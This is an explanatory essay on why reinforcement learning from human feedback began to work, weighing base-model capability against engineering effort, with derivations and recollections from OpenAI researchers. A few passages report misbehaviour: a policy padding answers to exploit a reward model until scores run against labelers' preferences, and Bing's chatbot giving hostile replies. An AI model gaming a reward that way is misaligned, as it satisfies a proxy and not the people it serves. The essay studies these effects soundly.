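# Why training language models from human feedback began to work: model capability or engineering effort

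## How training from human feedback works, and two explanations of its success

Training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI tried it on its model GPT-2 in 2019, with mixed results. By January 2022 it had used the same basic method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose answers people strongly preferred to GPT-3's. In between, OpenAI's models had grown from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 175 billion. The company had also got better at instructing the people who give feedback, collecting data and running the reinforcement learning. Which of these changes made the method work is still disputed. RLHF is still in use, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one established part of a longer series of training stages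 that leading models now go through.

### Base models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. A base model has been trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. It learns a great deal that way but doesn't develop a habit of answering people. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model filled in George W. Bush, then continued with text about an online gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

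Without the later training, a language model may continue a request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, includes an example in which GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same sort: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts how the text would continue if it appeared on some random web page. On a web page, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises.

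### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline, which became standard. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which paid labelers write good answers to prompts and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective as before. For the moon prompt, a labeler might write three plain sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the moon. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

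After SFT the model answers the request instead of adding to the list. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the training objective for imitation doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

So the next step is to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. The SFT model writes several answers to the moon prompt. One might be simple and right, another right but full of orbital mechanics, and another might put the landing in 1959. A labeler ranks them. OpenAI showed its labelers between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer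 swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

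The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the plain moon answer scores 1 point above the one about orbital mechanics, the reward model assigns a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, to a labeler preferring it. The loss for that comparison is 0.31 if the labeler does prefer it. If the labeler prefers the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, to narrow the gap. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

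The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model under training now goes by the name of policy, because it chooses outputs in order to earn reward. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, receives a prompt, writes an answer, and gets one score from the reward model for the whole answer. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the parameters, in small steps, so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely. Nobody labels anything during this loop, so it can run over far more answers than labelers could read. PPO tries to maximise the average of a penalised reward:

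$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

As before, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The policy writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, here the SFT model. The researchers choose $\beta$, which sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the whole term is called the KL penalty.

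Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta = 0.1$. If training has made an answer about the moon 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the log ratio is about 3 and the penalty is 0.3, which a 1-point gain in score easily outweighs. If the SFT model would practically never have written the answer, and training has made it, say, $e^{50}$ times as probable, the penalty is 5.

The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments. If it has learned that longer answers tend to win, the policy can earn reward by padding the moon story. When Stiennon and colleagues let policies optimise hard against one of their reward models, its scores eventually ran opposite to labelers' preferences. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model has seen and discourages it from settling on one stock answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed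 some ordinary text prediction into this stage to reduce the loss of performance on other tasks, known as the alignment tax. According to Axios, the finished model's reply to the moon prompt began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

The method is older than its use on language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. People compared video clips one or two seconds long and needed to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, for summarization and for continuing text in a given style. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters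 to summarize Reddit posts. InstructGPT followed in January 2022, with models of up to 175 billion parameters that responded to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers wrote.

### Two explanations

The capability account holds that human-feedback training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, and that GPT-2 could do too little for the method to help much. OpenAI leaned toward this view when it described the training of InstructGPT as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the process could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The account predicts that the GPT-2 team of 2019 would have gained little from the labelers, data and reinforcement learning code of 2022 if the model had stayed the same.

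On the engineering account, GPT-2 did poorly because of inconsistent labels, too little data and immature algorithms, all of which money and care can fix, so the same swap would have produced most of the later gains. Care can certainly achieve a lot on a fixed base model. Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the training after pretraining and left most of pretraining unchanged. But OLMoE dates from 2024, and its base model was far ahead of GPT-2, so the example doesn't show what the same care would have achieved in 2019.

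The two explanations also predict different results for the reverse experiment, training GPT-3 with the methods of 2019. It should have worked nearly as well as InstructGPT if capability explains the success, but poorly if engineering does. OpenAI published neither experiment, and its projects changed many things at once. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, report that they used larger models than the 2019 team, collected labels in batches, brought labelers into closer agreement with researchers and changed the algorithm.

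Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the newer method that produced the "reasoning" models, seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Lambert takes this as a sign that the models first needed enough underlying ability, but he also lists more stable training and better open-source tools among the reasons the method took off. This case therefore has the same two candidate causes as the earlier one, and they are hard to separate.

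Each factor may also raise the return on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people prefer a tuned model's answers to some fixed rival's 10% of the time with the old model and old methods, 20% of the time if either one improves, and 80% if both do. If the methods improve first, they seem to add 10 percentage points and the model 60; if the model improves first, those figures are reversed. Neither factor therefore has a fixed share of the credit, and both of the swaps described above would give disappointing results. Lambert's remarks fit this explanation fairly well. In his 2023 Interconnects essay *How RLHF actually works*, he wrote that the method "seems to need a very capable base model" and that preference data is the most central part of making models that people love.

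### What counts as success

Studies of human-feedback training measure success in different ways, and the choice of measure can decide which explanation looks right. The easiest test is to beat the untuned base model. On the moon prompt, almost any relevant sentence about astronauts is better than the base model's four more requests. GPT-2 trained with human feedback passed this test in 2019 on simple style tasks, so the capability explanation is wrong if it claims that the method does nothing for a model that weak.

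Beating a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is harder. Both models can answer, so a fair comparison isolates what the preference data and reinforcement learning added. Ouyang and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter SFT model as their standard baseline because it performed near the middle of the models they compared. A model can beat a supervised baseline and still be of little use. Labelers for Ziegler and colleagues preferred the tuned GPT-2's summaries to those of supervised models, even though the tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text.

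InstructGPT is known for something harder, being useful on open-ended requests. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompt data. The 2019 project never tested GPT-2 this way, because each of its models had one narrow task. A capability threshold is the lowest base-model ability at which a given method and level of effort produce a clear gain. The threshold could therefore be below GPT-2's ability for beating an untuned model and well above it for helping with open-ended requests.

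### Where a limit could sit

"Capability" needs the same care, because the pipeline contains more than one model and also depends on people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's problems into those of the policy, the reward model and the human feedback. A lack of ability can cause problems in any of the three, and the remedies differ.

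Training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces. If GPT-2 never writes a correct account of the moon landing that a child could follow, the reward model has none to score highly, and better labelers will not change that. This is the limit that matters most for the capability account, since the obvious fix is a better base model.

The reward model has to tell good answers from bad ones, and a weak one may miss the difference between an accurate moon story and a fluent false one. A larger reward model can partly replace the effort of collecting more data, and vice versa. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. At those rates, doubling the size helps about as much as tripling the data. The reward model can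 also be smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used reward models of only 6 billion parameters, even for the policy with 175 billion, because smaller reward models saved compute and the largest ones could be unstable in training.

Results also depend on who gives the feedback. In the 2019 project, when picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves and 25% expected by chance. Some labelers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which may be part of why the model learned to copy. Closer work with the labelers might have fixed those labels, but a larger GPT-2 would not have. Casper and colleagues consider mistakes from haste or inattention tractable, but they regard people's inability to judge very difficult work as a fundamental limit of the method. If a language model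 supplies the judgements (AI feedback), its ability matters too, and can be far greater than that of the model being trained.

The answer affects whether researchers can develop alignment methods (ways to make AI systems act as people intend) on weak models or must wait for capable ones. If engineering was the main obstacle, they could have worked out human-feedback training on small models years earlier, and when a new method fails on a small model, they should suspect a fault in the method or its execution. If capability was the main obstacle, such a failure is only weak evidence against the method, and the work requires access to models near the frontier. The AI company Anthropic took the second position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), arguing that some safety problems may appear only near human-level ability and that some methods need large models to work at all. A drawback of this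 position is that it gives safety researchers a reason to build the systems they are worried about. If capability and engineering multiply each other's effects, small models remain useful for finding bugs, but they will make a method look less valuable than it later turns out to be.

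## What the people who built it have said

Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has put the capability account very bluntly. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, he said that human-feedback training was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". (The voice is his. In a transcript of the Anthropic conversation that separates the speakers, the person with this line also answers to "Dario" and remembers writing the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google.)

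Amodei said this years later, when he knew how things had turned out, but he had said something similar before GPT-3 existed. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019, according to The Guardian's *The OpenAI empire*. Amodei told her that year that he wanted a language model people could interact with and give feedback on, one "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". In her later book about the company, Hao writes that the first GPT model was too limited for this, so Amodei worked with Alec Radford, who had developed it, to train larger ones.

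Amodei did not say in either remark exactly which model was too weak. Hao's account fits the first GPT. If that is the one he meant, Amodei's team hoped that GPT-2, the larger model that came out of the collaboration, would be strong enough, and his remarks don't explain why the results with it were mixed. If he meant GPT-2 as well, the team was right that the method needed a stronger model but underestimated how much stronger it had to be.

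"The whole reason" is also an overstatement. Chris Olah, another co-founder, said in the same conversation that OpenAI's safety team worked on scaling because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Hao reports that Amodei also wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible to increase OpenAI's lead over other developers.

Amodei gave a motive for scaling but described no test, which would have been stronger evidence. He and Paul Christiano, a colleague at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 paper with Ziegler, and the difficulties they discussed there were mainly data collection, ambiguous labelling and bugs. OpenAI never published a rerun of the project that fixed those problems but kept GPT-2 unchanged. Amodei saw many experiments that OpenAI never published, so he may have had good informal reasons for his view, but outsiders can't check them.

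### The 2017 prototype and what followed

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives a fuller history. He had led the 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games and meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype on LSTM language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and must store whatever it will need later in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens directly and is the design behind every GPT model, had not yet come out. Christiano writes that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

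This is probably a small point in favour of the capability account. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that LSTMs would have improved along a different slope as they grew, because some things are very hard to represent without a way to attend to distant text. But Christiano gives no task, number of labels or measurement for the prototype. As a first attempt, it also combined a weak model with immature methods. And he was deciding where to put his effort, which doesn't show that the approach couldn't work, since a team can sensibly drop a project that would have succeeded with another year of careful work.

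By Christiano's account, much of what followed was engineering. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first project, on GPT-2, in 2019. The team had to build "significant infrastructure" for scaling and working with language models because GPT-2 was still in development. Christiano's original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and he describes its next paper, the 2020 work on summarization, as "polishing the result" until it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to use the method in products, which resulted in InstructGPT.

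"Polishing" suggests that the 2019 result was basically sound and needed better execution, but the team did the polishing on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of the GPT-2 it had used before. The infrastructure is just as hard to count as evidence for only one explanation, since the team needed it both to run the training properly and to move to bigger models.

### Methods that needed larger models than expected

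Christiano and Irving saw human-feedback training as a first step toward methods for questions that people can't easily judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which won. In another, task decomposition, people split a hard question into parts and use AI systems to help answer them. Christiano calls a related scheme iterated amplification.

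In the discussion under his post, Christiano admitted to a "big miscalculation". He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a smaller member of the GPT-3 family, and he was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". OpenAI didn't publish Curie's size, but outsiders generally put it at about 6.7 billion parameters, which makes the full GPT-3, at 175 billion, only about 26 times as large. Christiano didn't specify whether he meant parameters or training compute, but a factor of 100 in either would put the starting point beyond GPT-3. That fits his other remark that most of the follow-up work to RLHF "didn't work that well for GPT-3" and seems to have started working later.

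Christiano's post defends his decision to work on RLHF early, but in the comment he concedes that others could have waited until models improved and spent the time on approaches that work better at small scale. He calls this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. Because the concession weakens his own case, it is some of the best testimony for a capability threshold.

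That testimony is about debate and decomposition, though, and it makes RLHF look comparatively undemanding. By 2020 the same group had RLHF working well for summaries on models no larger than Curie, while its more ambitious methods still didn't work well on a model 26 times the size. General carelessness doesn't explain that difference well. The group may have put less time into the newer methods, but a simpler explanation is that each method needs its own minimum level of model capability, and RLHF on a narrow task needs fairly little.

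When Patel asked whether alignment research requires scale, Amodei compared safety and scaling to two snakes coiled around each other and used the same example. He said that in 2018 he and his colleagues at OpenAI thought human feedback wouldn't quite be enough and that debate and amplification would take them further. When researchers tried debate, they were "really limited by the quality of the model". A person has to follow the arguments to pick a winner, so if the models ramble, the verdicts are of little use for training. He thought debate needed models at the frontier of the time, or beyond it for some topics. In his view, coming up with a method is a very small part of the work, and most of the learning comes from trying it on a capable model.

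*Core views on AI safety* argues that many methods need large models, and gives debate and Constitutional AI as examples. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs against a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human labelers. RLHF isn't among the examples, which makes sense because people do the judging in ordinary RLHF, whereas Constitutional AI also needs a model that can read a principle and apply it. In the founders' conversation, Jared Kaplan recalled that the first versions of Constitutional AI were quite complicated. Because AI systems are good at multiple-choice exams, the team could replace some of that engineering with a prompt that told the model what to look for.

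Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it described the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. That reason would be much weaker if small models were good enough. Amodei also has a personal stake. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), OpenAI gave him 50–60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, and by mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion for Anthropic. But he was making the argument before ChatGPT made large models profitable. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), an interview published eight months before ChatGPT, he described the company as a bet on "scaling plus safety" and large models as a prerequisite for the things its founders cared about. The remark to Hao predates even the company. The timing makes it more likely that he was sincere, but doesn't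 show that the argument is correct.

In the 2022 interview, he also gave a reason to expect thresholds. As models grow, their average accuracy at predicting text improves smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. He said a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got 70 or 80% right. A year later he told Patel that the jump can be partly an illusion, because the probability a model gives to the correct sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets sums right. If RLHF behaves the same way, a weak model could be getting closer to the point where feedback helps, while every attempt to train it still looks like a failure. Addition is only an analogy, though, and he gave no similar figures for RLHF.

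### Accounts that give more credit to training

Amodei told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3, it seemed to have grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to scale. In 2020 he thought that perhaps a model of that kind should get as much reinforcement learning as it had pretraining. He later concluded that scaling had much further to go, but his first reaction suggests that he already considered GPT-3 capable enough to make extensive further training worthwhile. Together with his remark about models that weren't smart enough, this would place the important change somewhere in the wide range between the first GPT and GPT-3.

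Christiano had a similar argument about ChatGPT with a commenter, Oliver Habryka, who argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that capability had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The biggest problem with earlier chatbots, he wrote, was that their underlying models were "way way weaker than GPT-3.5". He also thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues.

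Christiano's evidence for the last point was a pair of OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, including on model outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. He had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters suspected that OpenAI had changed more than the last stage of training, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Even if he was right about the two models, that would show only that reinforcement learning adds little to good supervised data on a strong base model. People's judgements still went into choosing that data, so the comparison is weak evidence against human feedback in general.

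Christiano had an interest here too, because critics had accused him of speeding up AI by making language models more useful. If the gains came mostly from the underlying model, and imitation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, he was less responsible for the boom. This interest makes these comments less persuasive than his admission about Curie, though it doesn't explain away his view.

Habryka answered with a counterexample, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which ran on a very capable OpenAI model and became notorious for hostile replies. He believed Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, and pointed out that Sydney repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002. Both were guessing about what Microsoft had done. If either was right, a strong base model was not enough to produce good behaviour without careful tuning, which the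 simplest version of the capability account tends to leave out.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who invented PPO and whose team built ChatGPT, goes furthest in crediting know-how. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have built something in 2018 or 2019 "that would get to GPT-3.5 level". As evidence, he cited nanoGPT, a compact program for training GPT-style models that one person wrote in half a year, using a single machine. TeamDay takes him to mean that the barrier was a lack of insight rather than resources.

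Schulman is guessing about a project that nobody ran, and a small program for training a GPT-style model is far from a system as good as GPT-3.5. People with full hindsight would have known how to choose better pretraining data, how long to train, and how to collect feedback, so they could have started from a better base model than GPT-2. He didn't claim that better labels would have made GPT-2 itself good enough. If he is right, it could be true both that human-feedback training needed a capable model and that nobody had one in 2019 because they lacked the engineering knowledge to build it.

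## Theory: what a weak starting model prevents, and what better training can repair

The participants' accounts rest on memory and judgement, but part of the dispute can be settled exactly. The reinforcement learning step maximises a penalised reward, and a short calculation gives the best policy it can reach from a given starting model.

### The best possible policy

For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise the average penalised reward:

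$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as before, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the starting model. Because $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

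The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values over all possible answers add up to some number $Z(x)$ that is usually not 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the objective becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation, and Ziegler and colleagues used the result in 2019.

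The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales. Two answers with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, and an answer with zero starting probability stays at zero. Training therefore re-weights what the starting model can already produce. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice the size of that probability matters.

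Suppose that every answer to the moon prompt is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. The starting model writes a good one with probability $p$, and $\beta=0.25$. The best policy multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{1/0.25}=e^4$, about 54.6, so its share of good answers is

$$\frac{p\,e^{4}}{p\,e^{4}+1-p}$$

The share rises to about 86% if $p=0.1$, but only to about 0.5% if $p=0.0001$. The odds improve by the same factor in both cases, but the second model still fails more than 99 times in 100. A model would have to start at about 1.8% to reach 50%.

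The penalty explains the difference. A policy that gives only good answers has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least $\ln(1/p)$, which is 2.3 nats for the first model and 9.2 for the second (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under the natural logarithm). At $\beta=0.25$, the smallest possible penalties are therefore 0.58 and 2.3 points. Switching from bad answers to good ones adds at most 1 point of reward, so giving only good answers raises the reward minus the penalty for the first model but lowers it for the second.

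If researchers lowered $\beta$ to 0.1, the second model could give good answers at most 69% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used a $\beta$ as low as 0.03 for Reddit summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that setting, one extra standard deviation of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 300 trillion. For the style tasks, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Penalties this loose probably did little to hold GPT-2 back. But a loose penalty lets the policy drift to text on which the reward model is unreliable, and it doesn't help training find good answers.

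Actual training can also fall short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's results with the calculated optimum on a 124-million-parameter model, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well below the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap, so that part of the shortfall was not due to the base model.

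### When every sample scores about the same

Labelers can prefer a good answer only if they see one. In the 2019 project, they chose among four samples at a time. If each sample has probability $p$ of being good, at least one of the four is good with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. In 10,000 comparisons, labelers would see a good answer about 3,400 times if $p=0.1$ and about 4 times if $p=0.0001$. The remaining comparisons would teach the reward model only how to tell bad answers apart.

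Reinforcement learning then runs into the same scarcity. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how strongly a prompt can push the model's parameters toward higher reward:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

$V(x;\theta)$ is the average reward for prompt $x$ when the policy has parameters $\theta$, and the left-hand side is the size of its gradient. $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's raw token scores are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own answers. If that deviation is close to zero, the gradient is too, however poor the answers are. This is because reinforcement learning makes answers more likely when they beat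 the policy's average, and none beats it by much when they all score about the same.

In the moon example, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.3 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, so the second model's limit is about ten times lower. The gradient itself can shrink much more. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of a good answer, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 900 times smaller for the second model.

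The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates, but not to supervised fine-tuning, which pushes the model directly toward a demonstrated answer even if the model would almost never have written it. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues showed that cutting the standard deviation by a factor of ten makes reinforcement learning about 100 times slower, but adds only a fixed amount of time to supervised fine-tuning.

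They also tested seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, a Google model of about 220 million parameters. Three of the datasets, all run with T5-base, had many prompts on which the rewards were low and barely varied. The model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, much as GPT-3 did with the moon prompt. On one of the three, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output didn't help. GPT-2 had little such trouble with film reviews, where rewards varied more between samples. This fits its success in 2019 at continuing text in a given style.

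More samples alone would not have fixed the problem. On classification tasks small enough for the gradient to be calculated exactly, reinforcement learning still stalled where rewards barely varied, while models trained by imitation learned quickly.

Reinforcement learning needed surprisingly little imitation beforehand. On the story questions, 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps were enough for it to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. T5-base probably already had most of the ability to understand stories, and the demonstrations got it to attempt the task. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it the ability itself. A low $p$ can therefore mean that a model doesn't attempt what people want, which takes little training to fix, or that it attempts it and fails, which takes more. Razin and colleagues used fairly small models and no rewards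 learned from human feedback, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the OpenAI projects.

Human comparisons can ease the problem, because labelers can prefer the less bad of two bad answers. A reward model trained on such choices can score answers differently even when none is good, though how much the scores vary depends on the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can work better. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. This dependence would complicate the experiment of training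 GPT-2 with the methods of 2022. OpenAI's 2022 reward model had learned from answers by much stronger models and might have scored nearly all of GPT-2's answers as equally bad, so a fair test would need a new reward model.

Dropping reinforcement learning doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit for pairs that the model samples itself, showing that the gradient is small when preferences between its answers barely vary. In one of the paper's experiments, training on the 10% of prompts with the most varied preferences worked better than training on all of them. Choosing better prompts is therefore part of the remedy, and it requires no change to the base model.

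### How coverage limits reinforcement learning

In later theory, coverage is a model's tendency to produce good answers. It is often measured by the average number of samples needed to get a good one, which is 10 when the probability of a good answer is $p=0.1$ and 10,000 when $p=0.0001$. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also showed that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage, which helps explain why larger pretraining runs make later training easier. But in its test on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's text prediction was still improving, so a base model that predicts text better is not always a better starting point.

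Poor coverage can greatly increase the number of answers that need a reward. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) found that this number grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the starting model's probability of the correct answer. If the starting model does little better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

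Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the cost of feedback from the cost of computation. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can keep the number of rewards low even when coverage is poor. The number of samples the computer must draw has a floor that no algorithm in their framework can avoid:

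$$T_{\mathrm{comp}}\;\gtrsim\;\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the moon example with $p=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.25$, the factor is a manageable 54 or so, but only 0.5% of the model's answers are good. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 allows 69% good answers, but the factor rises to about 6,900. Better algorithms can thus save labelers a lot of work, but they still need either a starting model that sometimes produces good answers or a lot of computing power.

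Partial credit can avoid the need for exponentially many attempts. Opening a padlock with ten dials of ten digits each could take ten billion attempts, but it would take at most 100 if the lock clicked whenever a dial was right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved something similar for rewards given after every token instead of only at the end.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas by varying $p$ directly. The researchers rewarded several of Alibaba's open Qwen models for producing one exact film quotation, with no partial credit for near misses. They then repeated the training on copies they had first fine-tuned to produce the quotation some of the time.

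| Model | Original model: before → after reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned copy: before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The largest model failed completely because it never produced the quotation, while a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded. Size helps only by making good answers more likely, and fine-tuning can sometimes do the same.

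Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. It started at 3.9% correct, about the same as Qwen2-7B on the quotation, but reached only 10.2% when they rewarded only the final answer. A similar $p$ led to success on one task and near failure on the other, which counts against a single threshold for all tasks. With partial credit for five intermediate results, the same model reached 92.2%. That reward was unusually good because the researchers built it for one problem whose solution they knew. Labelers who give human feedback also give partial credit, but they may give it for the wrong things.

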